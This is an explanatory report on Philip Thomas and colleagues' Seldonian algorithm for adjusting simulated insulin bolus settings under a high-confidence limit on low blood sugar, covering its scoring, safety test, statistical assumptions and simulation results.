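# Philip S. Thomas's Seldonian algorithm for insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes

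## The dosing problem and how the study scored a day's blood sugar

The Seldonian algorithm for insulin dosing is a machine learning program that adjusts the mealtime insulin settings of a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. It changes the settings only when past data give high statistical confidence that low blood sugar will not become more prevalent. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* presented the algorithm in Science on 22 November 2019. Four of the paper's six authors, Philip S. Thomas, Andrew G. Barto, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun, worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Bruno Castro da Silva was at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and Emma Brunskill was at Stanford. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Thomas and Brunskill focused on the reinforcement learning experiments, which include the diabetes work.

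Thomas and five colleagues used insulin dosing as the high-risk example in a paper mainly about a general way of designing learning algorithms. In their approach, the person using the algorithm defines a harmful outcome and sets a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with that outcome. They named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their other examples predicted students' university grades under various definitions of fairness. They offered the insulin example as a proof of principle, not as a program for clinics to run.

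### Insulin at mealtimes

Insulin is a hormone that helps muscle and liver take up glucose, the sugar in the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. Patients who get no insulin die within days or weeks (Bastani, 2014). Bastani's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning*, supplied most of the experimental setup for the Science paper.

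Patients replace their missing insulin in two ways. Basal insulin acts slowly and regulates blood glucose between meals. Bolus insulin acts fast, and patients inject it just before eating to counter the rise in blood glucose from the meal. In their simulations, Thomas and colleagues held the basal dose constant and let the algorithm change only the bolus.

A bolus can be too small or too large, and the two errors do harm at different speeds. Too little insulin causes high blood sugar, or hyperglycemia, which the paper defines as 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) or above. Its damage is mostly slow. Bastani describes nerve, kidney and eye complications that develop over two to ten years. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which the paper defines as 70 mg/dL or below. The brain depends on glucose, so the effects come quickly, starting with sweating and palpitations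 and progressing in bad cases to confusion, coma and death. Thomas and colleagues cite research that severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality rate. They add that repeated moderate episodes impair the patient's ability to notice the next one, which matters to someone deciding whether it is safe to drive.

In practice, no treatment rules out hypoglycemia completely, so a dosing rule cannot reduce high blood sugar as far as possible while never allowing hypoglycemia. Anyone who sets a dose is trading the danger of high blood sugar against the danger of low blood sugar.

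### The bolus formula

Many patients work out the dose with a bolus calculator, a rule that says how much insulin to inject before a meal. It may run inside an insulin pump or on a phone. The version in the study is simple:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

The first term corrects for the patient's blood sugar before the meal. CF, the correction factor, is the expected fall in blood sugar, in mg/dL, from one unit of insulin. The second term covers the food. CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Both numbers differ from person to person. The paper's supplement inverts the unit of CF, giving it as insulin units per mg/dL. The arithmetic works only with mg/dL per unit, the unit used in a later software tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*.

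Suppose a patient has a reading of 158 mg/dL and a target of 108, and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5, the correction is 50 / 12.5 = 4 units and the meal needs 60 / 10 = 6 units, so the dose is 10 units. If the reading were 90, below the target, the correction would be negative and the dose would be about 4.6 units. At the original reading of 158, lowering the CR to 8.5 and the CF to 10 raises the dose to 5 + 7.1, or about 12.1 units. Because the formula divides by both settings, a smaller CR always means more insulin for the meal, and a smaller CF always means a stronger correction.

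Two extra units can make a large difference. Thomas and colleagues compared these two pairs of settings over 300 simulated days each, and for their simulated patient the first pair was close to the best available while the second caused frequent hypoglycemia. Bastani had already found that the best settings lay close to some of the worst. When he plotted the quality of blood sugar control against the two settings, the good values of CR formed a ridge with a sharp drop on the low side. CF hardly mattered along the ridge, because a patient who covers meals correctly has little left to correct.

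Nobody has such a plot for a real patient. A physician makes a first guess from facts such as age and weight, then adjusts it using a diary of meals, injections and readings. Bastani reports that diabetologists encourage a visit for these adjustments every three to six months, and that patients in countries with few doctors may wait far longer. In his thesis, he tried to automate the adjustments. On twenty simulated patients, his methods often did about as well as an expert diabetologist.

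### One day as one piece of evidence

Both studies use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of decisions without being given the correct answers. A policy is a way of making those decisions. In the Science paper, a policy amounts to one pair of CR and CF values, which the simulated patient uses for a whole day. The record of that day, called a history, consists of 1,441 blood glucose readings, one for every minute from midnight to midnight. A formula converts the history into a single number, the return, which is higher for a better day.

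Both studies used simulated patients from the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS), which grew out of research at the universities of Padova and Virginia. Thomas and colleagues used a newer version than Bastani had, but they largely kept his design. This included his blood sugar target of 6 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), or 108 mg/dL, and a dosing formula that doesn't account for insulin still active from an earlier injection. It also included three meals a day, with random times and sizes. In the thesis, supper comes at around six in the evening and averages 70 grams of carbohydrate, with a range of 50 to 90. At a CR of 10, that range alone changes the dose by up to four units.

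Because meals vary randomly, the same settings produce both good and bad days, and one day's return is weak evidence of how good the settings are. The expected return, the average over a very large number of days, is what matters, but an algorithm with a few months of records can only estimate it. In the comparison of the two pairs above, returns varied so much from day to day that a short record would not be enough to reliably identify the better pair, even though one of them was dangerous.

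### Two scores for the same day

Thomas and colleagues gave every simulated day two scores. The main return is the one that the algorithm tries to raise. For each minute it takes the distance between the reading, g, and the target of 108 mg/dL, squares that distance, and divides by a constant:

- below 108 mg/dL: −(g − 108)² / 1623
- at 108 mg/dL or above: −(g − 108)² / 3246

The day's return is the average of these values over all 1,441 minutes. A day spent entirely at 108 would score zero, and any other day would score less. The odd constants come from a change of units. In mmol/L, the penalty is a fifth of the squared distance from the target for readings below it and a tenth for readings above it, so a low reading is penalized twice as heavily as a high one equally far from the target.

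The second score counts only low readings. A minute at or above 108 mg/dL scores zero, and a minute below it gets the same penalty as before. Thomas and colleagues call the expected value of this score the "prevalence of low blood glucose". They write it as a negative number, which becomes more negative with more low blood sugar. The rest of this report drops the minus sign and calls the resulting daily penalty the "low-glucose score". The table gives the penalty for a single minute at several readings.

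| Reading (mg/dL) | Penalty in the main return | Penalty in the low-glucose score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 70 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 1.60 | 0 |

The second score is needed partly because the main return can reward a change that causes hypoglycemia, even though it penalizes low readings at double the rate. In the table, a minute at 180, the threshold for hyperglycemia, carries a penalty of 1.60, while a minute at 70, the threshold for hypoglycemia, carries 0.89. (A reading has to fall to about 57 before its penalty matches that of 180.) New settings that turned some minutes at 180 into minutes at 70 would therefore improve the main return. They would worsen the low-glucose score, so a separate limit on that score blocks them. An algorithm working from estimates can also pick settings that are worse by every measure,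 however heavy the penalty. The safety test addresses both problems by checking the low-glucose score before any change goes through.

The exact curve is a matter of choice. Thomas and colleagues credit their main return to Bastani, but the score function in his first chapter has a different shape. It is also best at 6 mmol/L, but worsens exponentially below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) and linearly above 8 mmol/L (144 mg/dL). Its steep part therefore begins near the threshold for hypoglycemia, while the squared penalty in the Science paper starts at the target itself.

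### Low blood glucose and hypoglycemia

The low-glucose penalty starts at the target of 108 mg/dL, which affects what the paper's safety claim means. A reading of 100 is healthy (Bastani gives the normal level as about 5.5 mmol/L, or 99 mg/dL), but it still adds to the low-glucose score. Although the penalty at 100 is less than a twentieth of the penalty at 70, these small penalties can add up, because a patient can easily spend many hours a day slightly below the target and only minutes in real danger.

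Two invented days can have almost exactly the same low-glucose score, about 0.04, but very different amounts of hypoglycemia. On the first, the patient's blood sugar stays at 100 mg/dL all day, which involves no hypoglycemia. On the second, it spends 64 minutes at 70, which is hypoglycemia, and never drops below 108 the rest of the time. If new settings replaced days like the first with days like the second but with only half an hour at 70, the score would fall by roughly half even though the patient would be worse off. A guarantee that the low-glucose score will not rise therefore does not guarantee that hypoglycemia will not become more frequent, though in the paper's main simulations the algorithm's changes reduced both.

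There is still a good case for the score. Counting the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL gives an hour at 69 the same weight as an hour at 45, and gives an hour at 71 no weight. The squared penalty rises with severity, which matches the danger more closely. It also provides some information from nearly every day of data, while a count of rare events provides little.

The public description of the work is simpler than the experiment. On Thomas's website, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a medical researcher labels each trace of past blood sugar according to whether it contains readings below the threshold for hypoglycemia. Given those labels, according to the website, the algorithm guarantees with high probability that it will not change the controller in a way that increases "the frequency of hypoglycemia". That description is accurate for labels of this kind, because if each day scores −1 when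 it contains hypoglycemia and 0 when it does not, the average over many days is, apart from the sign, the share of days with an episode. But this score ignores how low blood sugar falls and for how long, so a day with five minutes at 68 and a day with four hours at 45 both score −1.

The framework accepts either definition. The main text of the Science paper gives the yes-or-no label as an example of a user's choice. In the supplement, Thomas and colleagues try other measures, including time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, and they leave it to medical experts to decide which definition suits real treatment. But the headline result, shown in the paper's diabetes figure, used the severity score. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and two of their Science co-authors, described the measure of harm as the prevalence of hypoglycemia.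 By 2019 the wording was the prevalence of low blood sugar, "with particularly large penalties for hypoglycemia". The later wording fits the formula better, but a reader who comes to the paper from the website or the preprint could easily miss the difference.

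## How the algorithm decides that a change is safe

The limit on low blood sugar takes the form of a condition on the algorithm as a whole:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, which records the CR and CF that the patient used each day and the blood glucose history that followed. The algorithm, a, is a function of this data. Its output, a(D), is either a new set of dosing settings or No Solution Found (NSF), which leaves the current dosing unchanged. The function g measures harm as the expected low-glucose score under the new settings minus the expected score under the old ones, so it is above zero exactly when the change makes low blood sugar more common. (Thomas and colleagues subtract in the opposite order because their scores are negative.) The highest acceptable probability of a harmful change is δ, which they set at 0.05 for insulin.

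The condition involves a probability because, as Thomas and colleagues wrote in their 2017 preprint, nobody can guarantee in general that a learning algorithm will never cause harm. The probability describes how often the algorithm would err across the different sets of data it could receive. If it ran once on each of 1,000 separate 150-day records from copies of the same patient, with meals and chance events varying between records, it should give harmful new settings to at most about 50 of the copies. This does not mean that a particular answer has a 95% chance of being safe, since any given settings either raise the expected score or don't.

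The 5% is a share of all runs, not just those that change the settings. A run that returns NSF ("No Solution Found") counts as safe because it changes nothing. If 900 of 1,000 runs returned NSF and 50 of the other 100 returned harmful settings, the condition would still hold, although half of the changes would be harmful. As Thomas and colleagues point out, an algorithm that always returned NSF would also meet the condition, so meeting it doesn't show that an algorithm is useful.

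### Why a heavier penalty is not enough

A more familiar way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty for the harmful outcome, multiplied by a weight λ, from the objective that the algorithm maximizes. Thomas and colleagues have two objections to relying on this method.

Nobody knows the right weight, λ, for the harm in advance. If λ is too small, the harm barely affects the result, and if λ is too large, it outweighs everything else. In the student-grades example, a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26 grade points between the average prediction errors for male and female students. A weight of 1.0 cut the gap to 0.04, but the method still exceeded the limit of 0.05 too often. Finding a good weight takes extra data and analysis, which a physician may not be able to supply.

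The other objection would hold even if the penalty had the perfect weight. With little data, estimates are often wrong, and an algorithm that picks the settings with the best estimate tends to pick settings whose estimate is too good. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe, which favors policies whose estimated risk is too low. A penalty changes which settings count as best, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Suppose a dangerous pair of settings has only five days in the record, and by luck none of them contains a low reading. The estimated penalty is then zero, however large its weight.

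Thomas and colleagues argue against relying on a penalty alone, but they accept combining one with a separate safety test. For instance, the objective could reward lower insulin use while the test guards against low blood sugar. They also say that an algorithm that tuned λ, the penalty's weight, from the data and backed the result with confidence bounds would be an example of their approach.

### Choosing among 27 rectangles

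A physician first sets a range for each of the two settings. In the main experiment, CR runs from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15. Each day while the data are collected, the patient uses a new pair drawn at random from the starting distribution, in which every pair within these ranges is equally likely. The pair has to vary because using the same one every day would produce no evidence about any other pair.

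On a graph with CR on one axis and CF on the other, the starting range is a rectangle. The algorithm chooses among 27 smaller rectangles inside it, each with a quarter of its area. The smaller rectangles differ in shape, and they must overlap, since their areas add up to almost seven times that of the starting rectangle. One possible rectangle covers CR from 10.375 to 11 and the whole range of CF. Another covers CR from 9.75 to 11 and CF from 12.5 to 15.

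The algorithm therefore returns a narrower range of CR and CF rather than a single best pair. The patient still draws a random pair each day, but from the smaller rectangle. Thomas and colleagues chose this design partly because a physician can easily read such a range, while a more flexible policy might be a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The design also ensures that the algorithm never returns a value outside the physician's limits.

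### Judging new settings from old days

None of the 27 rectangles has yet been used to choose a patient's settings, so the algorithm has to estimate their effects from days recorded under the starting distribution. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The standard method is importance sampling, which gives each recorded day a weight equal to the probability of its settings under the new distribution divided by their probability under the old one. If a rectangle has a quarter of the original area, each pair of settings inside it becomes four times as likely, so days with those settings get a weight of 4. All other days get a weight of 0 because the new distribution never chooses their settings. The estimate is the weighted total of the daily outcomes divided by the number of all recorded days.

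That estimate is right on average but needlessly noisy, because the number of days that fall inside the rectangle varies by chance. Out of 40 days, about 10 should fall inside. If 14 do, and each has a low-glucose score of 0.01, the estimate is 4 × 14 × 0.01 / 40 = 0.014, which is 40% too high.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, removed this source of error. Their method drops the days outside the rectangle and multiplies the remaining weights by c, the probability that a draw from the starting distribution lands inside. It then divides by the number of days inside rather than by the total number of days. Here c is 1/4, so each weight becomes 1/4 × 4 = 1, and the estimate is the plain average outcome of the days inside the rectangle. Without the variance-reducing model that the main experiments added, the safety test therefore compares the average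 outcome of those days with the average outcome of all days.

The gain was large when Thomas and Brunskill tried both methods on the same simulated adult and starting range, with 30 days of data and new distributions that favored high values of CR. As those distributions narrowed, the variance of the ordinary estimate approached 0.06, a typical error of about 0.24. That error is about four times the difference in expected return between the best and worst settings in the whole range, which was only about 0.06.

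### The safety test

Even a good estimate can be wrong, so the algorithm compares cautious bounds instead of the averages themselves. For each rectangle it calculates an upper bound on the expected low-glucose score, and for the starting distribution it calculates a lower bound. A rectangle passes only if its upper bound is no higher than the starting distribution's lower bound. Each bound lies one margin away from the average:

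margin = t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the daily scores, n is the number of days, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-test, a standard statistical method for small samples. The multiplier grows as the required confidence rises.

There are 28 bounds, one for each rectangle and one for the starting distribution. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong, so the algorithm allows each a probability of δ/28, or about 0.0018. This works even though the rectangles overlap and share days, because the rule doesn't require independence. If each bound had a 5% risk of being wrong, the risks would add up to more than 1, and the sum would not limit the probability of an error.

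The algorithm discards every rectangle that fails. It then returns the remaining rectangle with the best estimated main return, the score that also counts high blood sugar. If no rectangles remain, it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

Whether the algorithm judges a change safe depends heavily on the length of the record. In an invented example, the low-glucose scores of all recorded days average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and those of the days inside one rectangle average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

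| | 150 days | 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days inside the rectangle | 38 | 10 |
| Lower bound, starting distribution | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Upper bound, rectangle | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The rectangle looks equally good in both columns, with a fifth of the average penalty. With 150 days of data, the two margins add up to less than the gap of 0.04 between the averages, so the bounds don't overlap. With 40 days, the margins add up to almost twice the gap, so the bounds overlap and the rectangle fails the test. If every other rectangle fails too, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF).

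Testing all 27 candidates raises the multiplier for the starting distribution. With 150 days, it is about 2.96, compared with 1.98 for a single candidate. The paper's algorithms for predicting grades avoid this increase by using one part of the data to pick a single candidate and the other part to test it, so the choice can't bias the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this split design to language models to limit the expected harmfulness of their responses. Thomas and colleagues also suggest the design for more complex insulin policies, where there would be too many options for a short list.

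### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian

Thomas and his coauthors call the insulin algorithm Seldonian in the main text of their Science paper, but by their own definitions it is quasi-Seldonian, the term they use in the supplement. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of harm at or below δ, while a quasi-Seldonian one does so only approximately because it relies on reasonable but false assumptions. The false assumption here is that the averages are normally distributed, which the t-test requires.

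Thomas and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that exact bounds need too much data. The invented example supports this argument. Hoeffding's inequality, the exact method they use elsewhere, requires only that scores stay within a known range. If no day could score above 1, roughly the score for an entire day at 68 mg/dL, matching the rectangle's margin of 0.015 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 14,000 days inside the rectangle, and therefore about 150 years of records. They also say that t-tests are common even in high-risk medical research.

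Still, a t-test is poorly suited to low blood sugar, because the worst days may be rare. Suppose that some settings cause a severe episode on one day in thirty and almost no low blood sugar otherwise. A sample of 10 days has a 71% chance of containing no severe episode, and a sample of 38 days has a 28% chance. When that happens, the average and the standard deviation are both too low, so the test underestimates low blood sugar and uses too small a margin for error. A yes-or-no label for hypoglycemia makes this worse. If no day inside a rectangle contains hypoglycemia, every score is zero, so the standard deviation and the margin are also zero, even if there are only a few days. This rarely happens with the severity score.

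### Independent days and a stable patient

The calculation also assumes that each day is an independent sample from the same distribution. But a patient's blood sugar at night affects the next morning's, and an illness can last a week. If neighboring days resemble each other, 38 of them contain less information than 38 independent days, and the margins are too narrow.

A patient's body and habits also change over months. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan, Thomas and colleagues say that earlier safe methods work only if the problem stays the same over time, which they call rare in practice. Their algorithm applies the Seldonian safety test to a forecast. It estimates how well each policy would have done at each point in the past, fits a trend, and compares the new policy's predicted future performance with the old one's. This handles gradual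 change, but not sudden jumps or changes that the treatment itself causes. Both could matter in diabetes, where repeated episodes of low blood sugar make the next one harder to notice.

### Averages and the baseline

Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would cover only an average over days. Suppose the old settings give a low-glucose score of 0.05 every day. The new settings give 0.02 on 29 days out of 30, but on the other day the patient spends six hours at 50 mg/dL, for a score of about 0.52. The new average is about 0.037, so the change counts as safe. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, raise a similar concern about treating groups of people, where a better average can hide harm to individuals. Their method limits the probability of treating someone whom the treatment would harm. The insulin algorithm avoids that problem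 because it adjusts each patient's dosing using only that patient's data, but it can still accept a few terrible days for a patient if many others are slightly better. A physician concerned about this could choose a score that counts only severe episodes, though rare events take longer to measure.

The algorithm compares each rectangle with a baseline of months of random settings, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their starting range includes dangerous ones. They chose this range deliberately because one with only good settings would leave little to improve or guard against, but it makes the test easier to pass. If the random settings average 0.05 and a physician's best single pair would average 0.02, a rectangle that averages 0.03 is better than the random settings but worse than the physician's pair. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by the same group at UMass,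 describes how the user can replace the comparison with a fixed ceiling. The algorithm then limits the chance of returning settings under which the harmful outcome is more common than, say, one day in fifty.

A ceiling wouldn't protect the patient while the data accumulate, when the only safeguard is the physician's range. If CR is drawn evenly between 8.5 and 11, it falls below 9 on one day in five, close to the values that caused frequent hypoglycemia in the simulations. Prinster and colleagues instead start with a policy that is already safe and use its data to limit how far a new policy may depart from it, so their limit on expected harm applies from the new policy's first use. For insulin, this would still need a safe policy with some daily variation, because their method also reweights past decisions.

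### Running the algorithm every month

The 5% limit applies to a single run. A clinic would probably run the algorithm again as new data arrived, and each run is another chance to make a mistake. Thomas and colleagues give the limit for k runs as kδ, up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.60 for 12 monthly runs and reaches 1 at 20 runs, where it no longer guarantees anything. The actual chance of error can be lower than these limits. Twelve independent runs that each had exactly a 5% chance of error would produce at least one error 46% of the time, and runs that share most of their data would usually produce one less often.

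If a clinic knows the number of runs in advance, it can divide δ equally among them. With a δ of 0.05 and 12 runs, each run would get about 0.004. In the invented example, the rectangle would then need about 180 days of data to pass instead of about 120, a noticeable but workable delay. Dividing δ equally doesn't help a clinic that wants to keep running the algorithm indefinitely, because each run's share would shrink toward zero.

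For that case, Thomas and colleagues suggest confidence sequences. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas explain that recalculating the interval as data arrive invalidates its guarantee. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a limit on the probability that any of them ever misses the true value. To build one, Karampatziakis and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value of the quantity being estimated. Bets against the true value are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 on those bets. The confidence sequence excludes any value against which the gambler has done so.

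Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences for a method called gated deployment. The current policy collects data until the sequence shows that a new policy is better, and the new policy then replaces it. This test remains valid however often anyone checks the results. The method was developed for problems with one decision at a time, and the insulin problem is nearly of that kind, since each day has one draw of settings and one score. It requires bounded scores and weights but does not assume a normal distribution, so it could address both the t-test's false assumption and the repeated runs. More recently, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) has used confidence sequences with data from policies that change over time, as they would once a patient moved to a smaller rectangle. The 2019 insulin algorithm does not use confidence sequences, and UMass still lists the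 reuse of data after an NSF answer as an open problem.

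## What the simulated experiments found

Thomas and colleagues ran their main experiment on one virtual patient, adult#003, from version 3.2 of the T1DMS simulator. They used the random meals and the starting range described earlier (CR from 8.5 to 11, CF from 10 to 15). They had picked that range after mapping the patient's average returns over a much larger area, with CR from 5 to 50 and CF from 1 to 31. The algorithm received records of 5 to 365 days, in steps of 5 days. For each length, the researchers ran 200 trials with different random meals and settings. For each rectangle that an algorithm returned, they simulated another 500 days with settings drawn from it to estimate whether the change made low blood sugar more common.

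The comparison algorithm was essentially the same program without the safety test. It used the same 27 rectangles and estimation method, and it always selected the rectangle with the best estimated main return, which already penalized low blood sugar.

### When each algorithm changed the dosing

The Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the dosing after only one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, and in every trial by about five months. (The supplement gives "5 months of data (roughly 180 days)", but 180 days is six months. The 2017 preprint had "6 months" there, so the revision may have changed the months but not the days.) The algorithm never returned a rectangle that raised the low-glucose score in any of the 200 trials, at any record length.

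The comparison algorithm changed the dosing every time. With short records, it often made low blood sugar more common. Thomas and colleagues do not state how often in the text, and their graph's scale ends at 40%. Once the records covered roughly 75 days, about 95% of its changes were safe.

The two algorithms differed in the same way on the main return. The starting rectangle had an expected return of −0.1116, and every change the Seldonian algorithm made improved on that, although its safety test covered only low readings. With little data, the comparison algorithm sometimes returned settings that were worse than the starting ones on its own objective. This supports the earlier argument against relying on a heavier penalty, because the errors came from poor estimates of the objective. The possible gain was modest, since the best single pairs in the range score about −0.10.

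### What the safety test cost

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the safety requirement caused little delay in this experiment. The comparison algorithm became reasonably safe at about 75 days, and the Seldonian algorithm began to change the dosing frequently at about the same point. A safety test that made poor use of the data would have kept returning No Solution Found (NSF) long after that.

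In the same results, the two algorithms differed mostly when the Seldonian one left the dosing unchanged. With more than 75 days of data, both usually made safe changes. With less data, the comparison algorithm changed the dosing on weak evidence, while the Seldonian one usually did not change it. For this patient, a physician could have waited 75 days, used the best estimate without a safety test, and faced about a 5% risk of a harmful change.

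Nobody could have known the 75-day figure in advance. The researchers found it by running hundreds of trials in a simulator where they could check the answers, and it may not hold for another patient or another definition of harm. The safety test uses only a single record to determine whether there is enough evidence to act.

The claim of little delay is also less certain than it looks, because Thomas and colleagues reported a longer delay in their 2017 preprint. They described the same patient, ranges, number of rectangles and number of trials, and the comparison algorithm again became 95% safe at about 75 days. But the Seldonian algorithm acted frequently only from 100 to 150 days, and "almost always" by six months. They attributed this "slight lag" to the safety guarantee. They therefore claimed improvements with three to six months of data in the preprint, and with one to five in the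 Science paper. They don't explain the change in either version. The starting return also changed, from about −0.115 to −0.1116, which suggests that they reran the simulations. A delay of one or two months would still be acceptable for most patients, but the difference shows that the delay can depend on details too small to appear in the published descriptions.

### Less low blood sugar, slightly more high

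Settings drawn from the starting rectangle left the patient hypoglycemic for 1.02% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day. Every change the Seldonian algorithm made reduced that time, at every record length. In these experiments, hypoglycemia fell along with the low-glucose score that the safety test limited.

A starting value of 1.02% is already low by clinical standards. The 2019 international consensus targets listed in *Time in range*, a review of ways to measure blood sugar control, call for most people with type 1 diabetes to spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. American guidelines for 2026 keep the 4% limit. For frail patients, the limit below 70 is 1%. Many real patients do worse than adult#003. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring on HbA1c*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes, 27% met the 4% target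 at the start and 42% after two years.

The starting range included dangerous settings, but on average it kept the patient well within the usual target. Any change could reduce hypoglycemia by at most about 15 minutes a day. Thomas and colleagues did not report the time spent below 54 mg/dL, where a reduction would matter most.

The Seldonian algorithm's changes reduced low blood sugar but increased the time spent at 180 mg/dL or above and slightly raised average blood sugar from its starting value of 111.63 mg/dL. Within this starting range, raising CR means less insulin at meals, which makes low readings rarer and high readings more common. The increase in hyperglycemia was small, since the graph's full scale spans a difference of less than 4%.

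It is unclear how much hyperglycemia there was to begin with. The supplement gives the starting value as 0.0583% of the time, or 50 seconds a day. The percent sign may be a mistake, in which case the value would be 5.83%, or 84 minutes a day. The scoring formula makes that unlikely. Each minute at 180 mg/dL or above carries a penalty of at least 1.60, so 84 such minutes would contribute at least 0.093 to a total daily penalty of only 0.1116. After also subtracting the penalty for hypoglycemia, so little would remain that blood sugar would have to stay within about 6 mg/dL of the target for most of the day, which is implausible with three meals. But 500 simulated days could hardly measure an event lasting 50 seconds a day as precisely as the graph implies.

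### Changing the definition of harm

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other definitions of harm, using 32 trials instead of 200. When harm was measured by the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data before it acted, probably because this measure covers only rare events. The rate of harmful changes stayed well below the 5% limit. It also stayed within the limit when harm was defined as any fall in the main return.

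The third experiment required the algorithm not to increase the time spent at 180 or above. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial, even with a year of data. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 rectangles and found that each would either increase hyperglycemia or lower the main return, so leaving the dosing alone was the right answer. The comparison algorithm still increased hyperglycemia after a year of data, and waiting 75 days, or any other period, would not have prevented this. More data made it better at finding the highest main return, and in this range a higher main return meant more high blood sugar.

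This experiment also shows a risk of setting only one limit. The published procedure does not check that the chosen rectangle has a better main return than the starting one, so a rectangle with low values of CR could pass the test by reducing hyperglycemia but cause more low blood sugar. That didn't happen here, probably because the differences in hyperglycemia were too small for the test to confirm. The algorithm allows a user who cares about both dangers to set a limit on each.

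### A worse starting range and ten virtual adults

Some settings cause both high and low blood sugar, so the two do not always trade off. In another experiment on adult#003, the researchers moved the starting range to CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10. The dosing formula suggests why settings in this range cause both problems. At a CR of 25, a meal with 70 grams of carbohydrate gets 2.8 units of insulin instead of the 7 it would get at a CR of 10, so blood sugar climbs. If it is still at 200 mg/dL before the next meal, a CF of 5 adds a correction of 18.4 units, compared with 7.4 at a CF of 12.5, and blood sugar can fall too far.

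With this range, the patient's blood sugar was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, each for several percent of the day. The Seldonian algorithm needed only a small amount of data to find changes that reduced both hyperglycemia and hypoglycemia, and none of the 32 trials produced a harmful change. The increase in hyperglycemia in the main experiment therefore came from starting near the best settings, where one can be reduced only by increasing the other.

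Thomas and colleagues also ran all four definitions of harm on each of the simulator's ten virtual adults, with 32 trials per combination. They kept the original ranges of CR and CF for everyone, although these were poor choices for some. They report that the Seldonian algorithm's rate of harmful changes was well below 5% in all cases, while the comparison algorithm frequently caused harm. Under the limit on hyperglycemia, the Seldonian algorithm typically returned NSF for eight of the ten adults, because for them too a better main return meant breaking the limit. (The footnote that explains this prints "hypoglycemic", but it refers to the hyperglycemia results.)

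The results for the ten adults show that the safety test did not depend on the peculiarities of adult#003. They are a poor measure of how much a patient would benefit, because any improvement depends on how badly the shared starting range happened to fit that patient. Thomas and colleagues make the same point.

### How much a record of no failures proves

Zero harmful changes in 200 trials at one record length puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harmful changes at about 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%. If the true rate were 1.5%, all 200 trials would still be free of harm about 5% of the time. With fewer trials, an unbroken run of successes would be weaker evidence.

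With 32 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%. The additional experiments are consistent with the guarantee, but no single experiment at one record length can confirm it, because that would take at least 59 trials without a failure. Combining the results for the ten adults would give a tighter limit on their average failure rate, though one unusual patient could still have a much higher rate than the others.

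Like the 5% limit, these upper limits cover all runs, including those that returned NSF. A patient whose settings are about to change would want to know what share of changes are harmful. If only 20 of 200 runs at some record length changed the dosing and none did harm, the upper limit on that share would be about 14%.

The researchers used 500 simulated days to judge each returned rectangle, so they could have misclassified one that was only slightly better or worse than the starting range. Any harm involved in such a mistake would be small.

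### Help from a second virtual patient

In the main experiment, the algorithm also used a model of a similar patient, which the basic procedure lacks. The model was another configuration of T1DMS whose responses resembled those of adult#003. The researchers used it as a control variate, to reduce the random error in the estimates. They did not use it to choose settings, because the values of CR and CF selected that way would have caused frequent hypoglycemia.

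Suppose, as an invented example, that the recorded days inside a rectangle have an average low-glucose score of 0.031, but by chance most of them used the lower values of CR in that rectangle. The model predicts an average of 0.026 for the pairs used and 0.020 for the whole rectangle. The difference, about 0.006, estimates the effect of this chance imbalance, and subtracting it from 0.031 gives a corrected estimate of 0.025. If all the model's predictions were too high by 0.01, the difference would still be 0.006. The model can therefore be useful even when it is wrong about the level of risk, as long as it is roughly right about how risk varies with the settings.

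Without the extra model, the results were similar but "not quite as strong". The algorithm sometimes returned rectangles that raised the low-glucose score, though with a probability well below the promised limit of 5%. The perfect record in the main experiment was therefore partly due to the extra model.

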